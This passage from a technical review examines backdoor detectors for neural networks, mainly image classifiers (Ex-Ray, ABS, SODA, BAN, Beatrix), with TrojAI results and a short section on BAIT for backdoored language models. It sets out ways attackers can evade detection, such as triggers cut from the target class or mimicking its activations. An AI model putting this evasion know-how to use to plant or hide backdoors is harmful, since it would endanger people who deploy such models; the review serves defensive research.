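Liu and colleagues summarise these results as a 78–100% cut in false alarms and a loss of 0–30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. The best value in each range comes from the small ImageNet set, which has only seven false alarms and seven backdoored models. On the TrojAI models, Ex-Ray removed 78–91% of the false alarms and lost 15–30% of the detections. The combined scanner missed 21–41% of the backdoored models, including those that ABS had already missed.

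In the polygon set of round 4, Ex-Ray's accuracy of 0.86 is only modestly higher than the 0.78 that calling every model clean would give, but Youden's J improves greatly in every row. A real scan would have to check for both polygons and filters, and either check could wrongly flag a clean model. In round 4, the two checks together would wrongly flag between 53 and 99 of the 504 clean models (11% to 20%), depending on how many of them both checks flag.

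The preprint gives an example of each kind of error. In one clean model, the victim and target signs were so similar that almost any small disturbance could change the model's prediction. The pattern that ABS found didn't resemble the features separating the two signs, so Ex-Ray treated it as injected. In a backdoored model, the two signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon. The trigger used the same features that naturally separate the two classes, so Ex-Ray classified the model as clean.

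### Leaderboard scores

The results on the secret test sets are better evidence than the table above, because the team chose its settings on the training models and did not know which test models were backdoored. Each detector gave a probability that a model was backdoored, and TrojAI scored these probabilities in two ways. Cross-entropy measures how far they are from the truth. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.693. The target for each round was half that, 0.3465. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

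| Round | Cross-entropy, ABS alone | Cross-entropy, with Ex-Ray | ROC-AUC, ABS alone | ROC-AUC, with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.324 | 0.736 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.323 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.322 | 0.549 | 0.902 |

ABS with Ex-Ray met the target in all three rounds. It ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second to K-Arm in round 3. Most teams had a ROC-AUC below 0.80 in round 2. In round 4, ABS without Ex-Ray did worse than a detector that always outputs a probability of 50%. The best entry's cross-entropy of 0.322 is what a detector would get by always giving the right verdict a probability of about 72%.

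Teams could submit repeatedly, so a leaderboard score may partly reflect luck. Luck doesn't seem to have mattered much here. Reese and colleagues analysed ten detectors that the Purdue and Rutgers team had submitted in round 4, and the detectors' average scores, 0.326 and 0.902, were almost the same as the published ones.

### What TrojAI has reported since

The programme's final report, from January 2026, has no new test of Ex-Ray. Its section on the method, written by the Purdue team, repeats the improvements reported in the original papers. A table of results by team lists ROC-AUCs of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90 for Purdue in rounds 2 to 4, but not which detector produced each score. A team from the research institute SRI scored slightly lower in rounds 2 and 3, with 0.88 and 0.91, and higher in round 4, with 0.93. Purdue's cross-entropy in round 4 was still slightly better than SRI's, at 0.32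 against 0.34.

The organisers also studied what made models hard to classify. In round 4, the network architecture changed the accuracy of the successful detectors by less than two percentage points. The number of triggers shifted the accuracy of the Purdue and Rutgers detectors by about eight points, and they did worse on models with a single trigger. If these detectors used Ex-Ray's rule, that would make sense, because a model with several backdoors gives the scanner several chances to find a trigger that fails the check.

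Reese and colleagues tried to run some of the older detectors on models from a later image round, in September 2022, which would have been a useful test of how well the detectors generalise. However, the programs couldn't load the new model files after an upgrade of the PyTorch software library. They also report that detectors easily overfitted to the training data or to the characteristics of a round, and that teams put a lot of effort into tuning for each round. For example, Liu and colleagues chose separate size limits for rounds 2 to 4.

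Overall, the programme's results support trigger inversion, which performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Reese and colleagues add that the method assumes the trigger is consistent and small in terms of the model's features, and that it can perform poorly when a trigger looks like ordinary data, as composite triggers do. False positives from clean models remained a problem throughout the programme, and the report lists distinguishing natural weaknesses from planted ones as a topic for future research.

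The Purdue team later developed BAIT for language models, which searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. BAIT works because a backdoored model that has produced the first word of that text gives each following word a high probability. The team tested it on models whose backdoor activates only when one phrase appears in the instructions and another in the user's message, and reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. This is a good result on a composite attack, but BAIT doesn't compare internal features, and the triggers were random sentences, not meaningful topics.

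### Dependence on the upstream scanner

Ex-Ray can only classify the triggers it is given. To test the effect of this dependence, Liu and colleagues replaced ABS with Neural Cleanse or K-Arm and ran Ex-Ray on CIFAR-10 models, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of two attacks, composite and reflection.

| Upstream scanner | Composite: accuracy alone | Composite: with Ex-Ray | Reflection: accuracy alone | Reflection: with Ex-Ray |
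|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| K-Arm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

(The ABS figures for reflection are for the sharp version of the attack.)

All three scanners do much better with Ex-Ray. K-Arm alone caught 3 of the 20 composite backdoors because it judges triggers by size, but when Ex-Ray examined the triggers K-Arm had found, it recognised 16 of the 20. K-Arm's search had therefore found useful patterns in most of these models, but its decision rule had discarded them. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that comparing features adds something to measuring size. However, false positives rose from one to six.

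Ex-Ray still works best with ABS. For composite backdoors, this combination gives four more correct verdicts out of 40 than either of the other two, which could be chance, but it also leads on reflections, by five and seven. The evidence from the TrojAI models is stronger. On the polygon models of round 2, Neural Cleanse alone had an accuracy of 0.483, and adding Ex-Ray raised this to 0.732, compared with 0.883 for ABS with Ex-Ray. (The paper lists 252 backdoored models for the Neural Cleanse test, but these accuracies fit the 276 that it gives elsewhere for this set.) Ex-Ray also raised the J of Neural Cleanse from 0.05, hardly better than guessing, to 0.33, about half that of ABS with Ex-Ray.

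Part of the gap existed before Ex-Ray was applied, because Neural Cleanse had missed 96 of the 276 backdoored models and flagged 332 of the 552 clean ones. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to 73, but it also cleared 53 of the 180 backdoored models that Neural Cleanse had caught. That is a loss of 29%, compared with 22% for ABS. Neural Cleanse therefore seems to produce fewer patterns in the backdoored models, and those it produces seem less suitable for Ex-Ray's comparison, though the paper doesn't explain why.

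Ex-Ray adds little to a scanner that already has few false alarms. The SRI team's system searches for triggers and then passes measurements from the search to a trained classifier. Ex-Ray raised accuracy from 0.536 to 0.685 when it was applied directly to the triggers in place of that classifier. When it was applied after the classifier, on 304 models not used in training, it raised accuracy only from 0.858 to 0.882, removing 8 of 17 false alarms and losing one detection. The classifier alone was more accurate than Ex-Ray with the same triggers, but it needed 800 labeled models from the same round of the competition for training. Ex-Ray needs no such collection, which is an advantage for a buyer with a single unfamiliar model.

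## Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody designed the attacks in the previous section to evade Ex-Ray, so those tests provide little evidence about what happens when the method's assumptions fail. Ex-Ray assumes that an injected trigger uses features foreign to the target class, that those features show up inside the network, that the inverted trigger uses the same features as the injected one, and that the few clean images show how the two classes naturally differ. Some of these assumptions can fail even if the attacker doesn't know about Ex-Ray.

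### Triggers cut from the target class

An attacker who knows the method can pick a trigger that already belongs to the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with pieces of a dog picture as triggers and "dog" as the target. They trained ten backdoored models for each of four patch sizes and scanned them along with 20 clean models.

| Patch size in pixels | Share of the picture | Pictures that the patch turns into "dog" in clean models | Backdoored models caught |
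|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8% | 39% | 10 of 10 |
| 120 | 12% | 56% | 10 of 10 |
| 160 | 16% | 63% | 8 of 10 |
| 200 | 20% | 70% | 5 of 10 |

Ex-Ray flagged 10% of the clean models throughout. With only ten models per size, the detection rates are uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the last one is 24% to 76%), but the drop is expected given how the method works.

The results for the two smaller patches are more surprising, because Ex-Ray still caught all 20 models even though these patches show only dog. Apparently, part of a dog doesn't always activate the network's dog features. In clean models the smallest patch works on only 39% of pictures, so the backdoor training had to supply the rest of the effect, perhaps by teaching the model to recognise that exact patch. Ordinary dogs wouldn't activate the features that do this. As the patch grows, the training adds less, which leaves less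 for Ex-Ray to detect.

Liu and colleagues reply that the largest patch may not be a meaningful attack, since using it is almost the same as stamping a dog picture on the image. They have a point, because a buyer who rejects the backdoored model and installs a clean one is still exposed to a patch that works 70% of the time. But the attacker may gain something from the training. The paper doesn't give the patch's success rate in the backdoored models. If it is close to 100%, as with most patch attacks, the training has removed nearly all of the patch's failures. Also, a truck with part of a dog picture covering a fifth of the image is still recognizably a truck, so the model's answer is wrong whatever the patch is made of.

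### Do natural and injected triggers still differ?

Some of the same researchers have argued that a trigger's origin matters less than Ex-Ray's verdicts imply. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) says a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on normal inputs and one fixed transformation moves most of a class's inputs to a target class, while people would still give those inputs their original label. Under this definition, an injected backdoor differs from a natural one only in that somebody tampered with the training data or procedure. The large dog patch therefore probably exploits a vulnerability in the clean models as well.

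Natural backdoors are common. Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch they compare it with covers 4.6% of the picture.

The researchers also looked for natural counterparts of the composite attack in 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, using patterns that replace half of the picture. The best pattern for each model worked on 99.95% of test images on average. They don't find this surprising, because half a picture of another class will usually change the model's answer. Retraining one model to resist small patches cut the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95% to 27%, but the rate for composite triggers stayed at 100%. Patches seem to rely on low-level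 quirks that retraining can remove, while half a picture can contain the actual content of a class, which the model needs.

For triggers this large, a high success rate is therefore no better than size at telling a backdoored model from a clean one.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger cannot be distinguished from any other feature. They call the line between the two "largely artificial". In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Every label was still correct, and a cat in a hat is unusual but possible. They also note that tennis balls push ordinary ImageNet models towards the class "tennis ball" without any tampering.

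Their argument is about finding poisoned examples in a training set, but it carries over to finished models. Every defence has to assume something, and an attack that violates the assumption gets through. Khaddaj and colleagues' own choice is to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They take $g(k)$ to be the model's average output on examples that have a feature, after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it, and define the feature's strength as

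$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

which is how much one more example changes the model. If a planted trigger is not the strongest feature, then some other feature would make a better trigger, and a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. This is close to Liu and colleagues' reply about the dog patch. It doesn't give a buyer a test, though, because measuring strength requires the training data and many retrained models.

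I would not conclude from this that the distinction is empty.

A planted white square does almost nothing in a clean model and works nearly every time in a backdoored one, whereas the large dog patch already works on 70% of pictures in a clean model. The useful measure is how much the tampered training raised the trigger's success rate, which is a matter of degree. Testing the trigger on other models could help to estimate this. Tao and colleagues built natural triggers on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests that they come from the shared dataset. A trigger that works only on the suspect model is therefore more likely to be injected. This check needs clean models with the same classes, which a buyer of an unusual model may not have.

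### Activations that resemble the target class

Ex-Ray also relies on the assumption that a planted trigger leaves a detectable difference inside the network. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption in two ways, both with patch triggers on CIFAR-10.

In one test, the backdoored model was trained, at increasing strengths, to produce internal activations for victim pictures with the trigger like those for real target pictures. Ex-Ray detected the backdoored model every time, but its false positive rate on 20 clean models rose from 0 to 65%. Over the same range, the backdoored model's accuracy fell from 89% to 82%. At the most extreme strength, its accuracy dropped to 10%, the level of random guessing.

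The rise in false positives is odd because the attack doesn't change the clean models, so a detector with fixed settings should flag the same ones each time. Perhaps the team changed the detector's settings at each attack strength to keep catching the backdoored model, and this made it flag more clean models, but they don't say. The perfect detection rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the preprint describes only one backdoored model per experimental setting.

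Liu and colleagues conclude that the strongest usable attack ruins the model's accuracy so badly that nobody would use it. That seems too strong. Lin and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model was only 82.7% accurate, though the two models may not be directly comparable, and a buyer without a reference model might accept 82%. Ex-Ray also starts to fail before accuracy falls that far. It flagged 35% of the clean models when accuracy was 86%, and 60% when it was 84%.

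The other test used triggers that resemble a third class in the model's output but the target class in its internal activations. Here the false positive rate stayed at 10%, and detection fell as the trigger grew:

| Trigger size in pixels | 120 | 140 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models caught (20 per size) | 100% | 80% | 75% | 65% |

The main text of the paper gives only the 75% figure. Liu and colleagues again say that the attack becomes less meaningful at 200 pixels because the trigger covers a large part of the picture. The argument is weaker this time because they don't report how often these triggers work in clean models, so there is no sign that the attacker could have succeeded without the backdoor. A 200-pixel trigger also covers only about a fifth of the picture, which is small compared with a composite trigger. Liu and colleagues let ABS search up to half of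 the picture for composite triggers.

Neither test involved a composite backdoor. In Lin and colleagues' face-verification model, a picture of persons A and B together had an embedding close to those of person C, which suggests that composite attacks may produce some of this resemblance even when the attacker doesn't aim for it. But an embedding comes from the end of the network, and Ex-Ray compares features from a slightly earlier layer, where those of A and B may still be separate. It is an open question how much an attacker could gain by also manipulating the earlier layer.

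In theory, there are also some backdoors that no comparison of features could expose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoored models that look exactly like honestly trained ones.

### Patterns unlike the planted trigger

The pattern that Ex-Ray receives from the upstream scanner may be very different from the attacker's trigger. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed that people could construct several effective triggers for a backdoored model without the original trigger or the training data. They concluded that a backdoor isn't really a secret, since anyone with access to the model can exploit it.

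Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, offer an explanation. A network compresses many different pictures into similar internal features, so many different patterns should be able to reach the region of feature space that the backdoor uses. To locate that region, they average the features of clean pictures and of the same pictures with the planted trigger, and take the direction from one average to the other:

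$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

In a CIFAR-10 model with a white-square backdoor, shifting the features of 100 clean pictures along this direction, without changing the pictures themselves, raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to 90% at 60% of the distance. At the full distance, it reached nearly 100%.

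They then searched for small changes to each picture that would move its features the same way. Across 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack, these alternative triggers worked 63–100% of the time. After one repair method, the planted triggers worked on only 9–21% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but new alternative triggers worked on 74–87%. After another repair method, the planted triggers worked on 8–10% and new alternative triggers on 63–85%.

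It's less clear that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. Abad and colleagues compute a separate change for every picture and leave the search for one pattern that works on all pictures to future work. Ordinary adversarial attacks, which only look for a small change that produces the target label, did as well or slightly better on the same CIFAR-10 network. Such attacks often fool clean models too. The paper shows that the planted triggers fail in clean models, but it doesn't test the alternative triggers there. Alignment with $d$ doesn't prove that a trigger uses the backdoor either, because moving along $d$ raises the target class's score, so other ways of reaching that class may point partly in the same direction. Some of the attack success that remained after the repairs could come from neural networks' ordinary vulnerability to small input changes.

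Abad and colleagues did not test Ex-Ray, but their idea could both help and hurt it. They argue that detection should be easier than people thought, since a defender needs only some pattern that activates the backdoor, not the original trigger. This helps Ex-Ray when the pattern activates the backdoor through features that don't separate the two classes, because that is the evidence Ex-Ray needs, even if the pattern looks nothing like the attacker's trigger.

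The search can just as well end at a pattern made of real target features, and Tao and colleagues' results suggest that such a pattern nearly always exists when the search covers half the picture. When they tested a model with a planted composite backdoor, the inverted trigger didn't look much like the planted one but had a success rate of around 100%. They took this as a sign that their detector had recovered the backdoor's features. But clean models gave almost the same success rate, so it can't be used to tell whether the search found the backdoor's features or real target features.

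When Ex-Ray finds no backdoor, that result covers only the triggers it examined, so it helps to examine several. If each trigger recovered from a backdoored model had an independent one-in-four chance of using the injected features, the chance that at least one did would be 44% with two triggers and 90% with eight. Real searches are not independent, because they start from the same pictures and follow the same gradients, and an optimiser that arrives at natural features once may do so every time. Ex-Ray detected 92 out of 100 composite models, which suggests that this was not a common problem with the standard attack.

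For the same reason, a model repaired using an inverted trigger may still respond to the attacker's trigger even after it stops responding to the inverted one.

### Too few clean pictures

The quality of the mask between the classes is limited by the images used to compute it. Round 4 of TrojAI had only two to five images per class, which causes problems at two points.

The comparison can fail because the upstream scanner accepts any pattern that moves the available pictures, even if there are only a few. The smallest dog patch, for example, moves 39% of pictures in clean models. If the scanner tests it on two randomly chosen pictures, it has a 15% chance of moving both. The chance of moving all of them falls to about 0.9% with five pictures and below 0.01% with ten. An optimiser does better than chance because it adjusts the pattern to the pictures it has. Liu and colleagues call the resulting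 patterns bogus triggers. These may have no connection with the natural differences between the classes, so Ex-Ray can easily mistake them for injected triggers.

The other problem is that the mask can include accidental differences between the two sets of pictures. Suppose that a layer has 100 feature maps unrelated to the classes, each active in a random half of all pictures. With two pictures per class, about 12 of the 100 will separate the two sets perfectly by accident. With five per class, the expected number is 0.2. The optimiser can't distinguish accidental differences from real ones, so any that affect the model's answer may end up in the mask. These accidental entries can make an injected trigger look natural if they happen to match its features. They can also displace features that really separate the classes, which makes natural triggers look injected.

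However, the competition results don't show a collapse. For polygon triggers, ABS raised far more false alarms in round 4 than in round 3, but Ex-Ray cleared most of the extra ones. Ex-Ray also wrongly cleared a larger share of the backdoored models that ABS had caught in round 4, though for filter triggers that share was slightly smaller than in round 3. The rounds also differed in other ways, such as the number of triggers per model. Isolating the effect of sample size would require scanning the same models with two, five, ten and twenty pictures per class, and Liu and colleagues report no such test.

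Even a sample of ten or twenty pictures can miss many of a class's features. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a model needs to generalise appear in only a few training examples. If 5% of a class's pictures have some feature, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of missing it, and a sample of two has a 90% chance. A natural trigger based on that feature would then seem not to belong to the class.

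The result also depends on where the pictures come from. In the hat experiment, a buyer with ordinary cat pictures would probably get a mask without hat features, so a hat trigger would stand out. If the buyer took the cat pictures from the altered training set, some of the cats might be wearing hats, and the same trigger could pass as natural.

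## Other detectors that examine internal features

Ex-Ray needs an inverted trigger, which it compares with ordinary members of the target class. Other detectors also examine a network's internal features but make different comparisons. Some never search for a trigger, and some work only once an attacker has started using one. Their published accuracies come mostly from tests on patches, filters and other artificial triggers, so for composite and semantic backdoors, each method's assumptions are often more informative than its accuracy.

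### Changing one neuron at a time

Sun and colleagues built their detector, SODA, for rare-feature backdoors such as green cars labelled as frogs. SODA doesn't look for an input that activates the neurons responsible. It changes one neuron at a time while the network processes clean pictures, and measures how far each class's output moves:

$$CA = \big|\,E[y_c] - E[y_c \mid do(x = x')]\,\big|, \qquad x' = ax + b$$

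Here $y_c$ is the logit of class $c$, $E$ is the average over clean pictures, and $do(x=x')$ means that the detector overwrites the neuron's value $x$ with $x'$. Sun and colleagues set $a$ and $b$ to 1, so SODA adds 1 to the neuron's value.

Adding a constant matters because a neuron that responds to a rare trigger may be inactive on every clean picture, and removing an inactive neuron changes nothing. In the four-feature example used earlier for Ex-Ray, the attacker's feature $f_4$ is 0 in all clean pictures. Adding 1 to it changes the score by 4, more than adding 1 to any other feature does. Sun and colleagues checked this on 14 backdoored networks by using triggered pictures to find the neurons that stand out only when the trigger is present. SODA's procedure, which uses only clean pictures, identified 90.3% of those neurons, along with 26.7% of the neurons that stand out only on clean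 pictures.

SODA profiles each class by the effects of all the neurons on it. It then correlates each profile with the average profile of the other classes and flags a class as a possible target if the correlation is unusually low. To find the victim class, it runs clean images of every other class through the model and picks the class whose images raise the suspected target's logit the most. Two naturally similar classes would raise each other's logits, so SODA discards pairs where the effect runs both ways.

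In the model that classifies an 8 on a blue background as a 3, the correlation is 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine classes. The outlier formula from Neural Cleanse gives class 3 an anomaly index of about 4.4, and no other class exceeds 1.6. The step that identifies the victim class has a less clear result. The average logit for class 3 is 1.67 on clean 8s and 1.08 on clean 5s, presumably because both digits look a little like a 3. The same formula gives class 8 an index of only about 1.6, below the usual cut-off of 2, so this step apparently uses a looser rule.

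SODA's step for finding the target may also be simpler than its causal description implies. SODA normally analyses the last dense layer. If only one linear layer separates those neurons from the logits, adding 1 to a neuron changes each logit by exactly the connecting weight, whatever the picture. The causal effect is then the size of that weight, and clean pictures are needed only to find the victim.

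Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 21 models trained on six datasets. Fourteen had backdoors, with triggers such as striped T-shirts and kangaroos on grass, and seven were clean. SODA classified all 21 correctly and identified the victim and target classes in all 14 backdoored models, taking under three minutes per model. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 78% for the detection rate and up to 35% for the false positive rate. When the researchers instead measured a neuron's importance by leaving it out, the same procedure identified the correct pair of classes in only three of the 14 backdoored models and flagged one clean model.

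SODA needs more data than Ex-Ray. Its clean set was 5% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 means 250 pictures per class, but those pictures don't have to contain the trigger.

An attacker who knew how SODA works could train the network to keep its last-layer activations uniform. When Sun and colleagues tested this, SODA still found the backdoor when the model's accuracy had dropped to 77%, and missed it only in models with an accuracy of 21% or less.

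The SODA paper does not test composite attacks, which it treats as a separate kind. It isn't clear how well SODA would detect them. A composite backdoor makes class C depend on neurons that classes A and B also use. This could make C's profile more like the average of the other classes, whereas SODA looks for a profile that is less like that average. The foreign-category attack has no victim class for SODA's second step to find, though the first step could still work.

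### Comparing two perturbations

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two detectors. DL-TND ("data-limited") needs at least one clean image per class, and DF-TND ("data-free") can work with random noise.

DL-TND takes each class $k$ as a possible target and runs two searches. One looks for a single small pattern that changes the model's answer on pictures of all other classes but not on pictures of class $k$. The other looks for a separate pattern for each picture that moves just that picture to class $k$. If $k$ is the target of a backdoor, both searches should end up using the same shortcut, so the network's internal response to the two patterns should be nearly the same. For picture $i$, the detector measures

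$$v_i^{(k)} = \cos\big(r(\hat{x}_i(u^{(k)})),\; r(\hat{x}_i(s^{(k,i)}))\big)$$

where $u^{(k)}$ is the shared pattern, $s^{(k,i)}$ is the pattern made for picture $i$, and $r$ gives the activations just before the final classification layers. The cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In the paper's example, the values for the real target class cluster near 1 and those for other classes scatter around 0. The detector flags a model if, for instance, the median for some class exceeds a threshold.

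With a threshold of 0.7 and two to five clean images per class, DL-TND correctly identified 82 of 85 backdoored models and 84 of 85 clean ones. On the same models, Neural Cleanse correctly identified 48 of the backdoored ones and 54 of the clean ones.

DF-TND starts from a random picture or from noise and searches for a small change that strongly raises the activations in the same layer, without aiming at any class. It then computes how much each class's logit has risen on average:

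$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_k(\hat{x}_i) - f_k(x_i)\big]$$

A class whose logit rises far more than the others is the suspected target. DF-TND had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 even when it started from noise, but the test included only ten backdoored and ten clean models. Both methods are worse at detecting weaker backdoors. When the attack worked on only 30% of triggered pictures, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.82 for DL-TND and 0.70 for DF-TND.

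The tests used dots, crosses, triangles and watermarks as triggers, plus one attack that leaves the training labels correct. None of the triggers was composite or semantic. Composite triggers are likely to cause trouble for both detectors. DF-TND relies on backdoors producing unusually high activations, but Lin and colleagues found no obvious increase in their composite models. DL-TND compares two artificial patterns with each other and never with real members of the target class. Both searches could find a strong natural trigger, such as antlers for the class "deer", and make a clean model look backdoored.

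### Separating a backdoor from ordinary features

Neural Cleanse limits the size of a trigger in pixels, which doesn't work well for warping attacks such as WaNet. Several newer methods constrain internal features instead. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, FeatureRE, as a search for a trigger whose internal features are separable from ordinary ones. FeatureRE builds on the observation that the activations behind a backdoor are orthogonal to the rest (they point in an unrelated direction). This premise is doubtful for a composite trigger, which consists of features that the model uses for its normal classes, so it is unclear how well FeatureRE works on such triggers.

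BAN, Xu and colleagues' own method, disturbs the network as well as the features. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean pictures. These errors spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model many of them are predictions of the target class, because the disturbance activates the shortcut.

This effect alone varied too much from run to run, so BAN adds a mask. As in Ex-Ray, the mask holds a number from 0 to 1 for each internal feature, but here it separates the features needed for correct answers from the remainder:

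$$\min_{m}\; \ell\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\, y\big) - \ell\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\, y\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here, $g(x)$ is the input to the last layer $f_L$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. BAN then runs the disturbed network using only the remaining features, selected by $1-m$. Accuracy drops sharply in backdoored models but hardly changes in clean ones. BAN flags a model if its wrong predictions concentrate in one class.

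The last term keeps the mask small, for much the same reason as in Ex-Ray. An earlier method, BTI-DBF, had no such term, and Xu and colleagues found that its mask tended to fill with ones and so failed to separate the features. BTI-DBF could fail on plain BadNets patches, whose features stand out less than those of more elaborate triggers. BAN detected backdoors 9.99% more often than BTI-DBF on average, and ran 1.37 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as fast on a 200-class ImageNet task.

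Xu and colleagues describe patches, blended pictures, warps and input-specific triggers, along with attacks adapted to evade detection, but they do not mention composite backdoors. Their method might well miss a composite backdoor, because the model needs the features of A and B to recognise those two people. The mask should therefore keep those features, leaving little of the backdoor in the remainder.

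Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) could help with this problem because it makes the separation for one class at a time. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) observe that a target class has evidence from both its own features and the trigger, while every other class has evidence only from its own features. Some of those other classes are still so easy to recognise that they look more suspicious than the real target.

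A linear example with three input features shows the problem and the remedy. Clean pictures of class 1 contain only the first feature, clean pictures of class 2 contain only the second, and the third belongs to a trigger for class 2. The model's weights are (3, 0, 0) for class 1 and (0, 2, 1) for class 2. A detector that searches for the input of length 1 with the highest logit finds 3 for class 1 and $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, for class 2, so class 1 looks more suspicious even though it has no trigger. If the input must also be orthogonal to the clean pictures of the class being examined, the highest logit falls to 0 for class 1 but only to 1 for class 2, because the trigger feature is still allowed.

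In a real network, CSO first learns a mask $v_t$ for the features that identify class $t$, using about ten clean pictures per class. It then adds a penalty to an existing detector's search:

$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \text{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(S_a(z),\; v_t \odot S_a(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $z$ is the input that the detector is constructing, $D_t$ is the set of clean pictures of class $t$, and $S_a$ gives the internal features. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the penalty applies only when $z$ resembles the class. The formula for learning $v_t$ has no term to keep the mask small, the same omission that Xu and colleagues criticised in BTI-DBF, though the two methods use their masks differently.

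Yang and colleagues added the CSO penalty to several detectors. It worked best with MMBD, which constructs an input that maximises the margin between one class's logit and the next highest. In their hardest CIFAR-10 tests, each backdoor targeted a single victim class and used as few poisoned images as the attack needed. For a small patch, MMBD identified the correct target class in 66% of scans without CSO and 96% with it. The share of clean models correctly classified as clean rose from 86% to 96%. In a harder version of the attack, where the trigger also appears on correctly labelled images of other classes, as some polygons did in TrojAI, detection rose from 40% to 70%. For WaNet, it rose only from 0% to 20%.

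None of the paper's thirteen listed attacks is composite, but the earlier toy model suggests that the approach might work on composite backdoors. In that model, C's logit was $1.5(a+b)+2c-0.5$. If the penalty forces $c$, the feature of person C, to 0, an input with both $a$ and $b$ at 1 still gives C a logit of 2.5, against 2 for A and for B, so C has a positive margin. In a clean model without the link from A and B to C, the margin can't be positive when $c$ is 0. Real features would overlap more than these do, and none of these papers reports testing the approach on composite backdoors.

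The researchers did test a trigger made from the target class itself. They blended random 8×8-pixel pieces of a dog's face into other pictures and labelled the results "dog". CSO with MMBD caught the backdoor in every scan when the pieces made up at most half of the blend, and in 90% of scans when they made up 80%. This doesn't show that CSO handles such triggers better than Ex-Ray, because the pieces cover only 64 pixels, and Ex-Ray missed no backdoored models until the dog patches in its tests reached 160 pixels.

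### Checking pictures as they arrive

Beatrix checks each image while the model is in use, comparing its internal features with those of clean images from the class the model predicted. Ma, Wang and colleagues (*The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, 2022) designed it for triggers that change from image to image, and also tested it on a composite backdoor.

The comparison uses Gram matrices. Write the feature maps of a layer as a table $v$ with one row per channel and one column per position in the picture. The Gram matrix is

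$$G = vv^T$$

Each entry of the Gram matrix is the sum, over all positions, of the product of two channels' activations. The diagonal entries show how active each channel is by itself, and the off-diagonal entries show which channels are active in the same places. For example, with two positions and two channels, one for feathers and one for wheels, a bird picture might have activations of (2, 1) for feathers and (0, 0) for wheels. Its feather entry is then 5 and the other entries are 0. If a picture with (0, 1) for feathers and (0, 3) for wheels is also classified as "bird", its feather entry of 1, wheel entry of 9 and mixed entry of 3 would all be unusual for that class.

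Beatrix also uses higher-order versions, $G^p = (v^p\,v^{pT})^{1/p}$, which give more weight to strong activations. For each entry, it takes the median over the clean pictures and treats values within ten median absolute deviations of that median as normal. It then averages how far the new picture's entries fall outside their normal ranges. The defender sets the alarm threshold from clean pictures, for example so that 5% of them score above it. The main experiments used 30 clean pictures per class.

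To test Beatrix on a composite backdoor, Ma and colleagues used Lin and colleagues' code to train a CIFAR-10 model that classifies an airplane and a car together as a bird. Beatrix detected 92.11% of the triggered pictures at a false positive rate of 5%. This is direct evidence that composite triggers can detectably change internal features, but it comes from a single attack on one dataset. Part of the change may come from the seam between the two halves, which the ordinary clean pictures lack. Mixed samples in the training set keep the model's output from depending on that seam, but the hidden layers could still respond to it. Pictures made from two halves of different birds would have been a fairer control.

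A model scanner has no triggered pictures, so it cannot use Beatrix in this form. Beatrix can also identify the target class by checking whether the pictures that the model assigns to a class form two distinct groups, but this works only if some of those pictures contain the trigger. A scanner could perhaps use inverted triggers instead, which would make Beatrix resemble Ex-Ray with a different measure of similarity. The method would then also share the problem that the search may have found a natural trigger.

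Ma and colleagues did not test semantic backdoors that work on unaltered pictures. If a backdoored model classifies a banana as a horse, the banana's Gram matrix should look unusual for a horse. But a clean model also has to put the banana in some class, and its Gram matrix would probably look unusual for that class too. An unusual Gram matrix would therefore show that the picture is foreign to the class, but not that the model has a backdoor.

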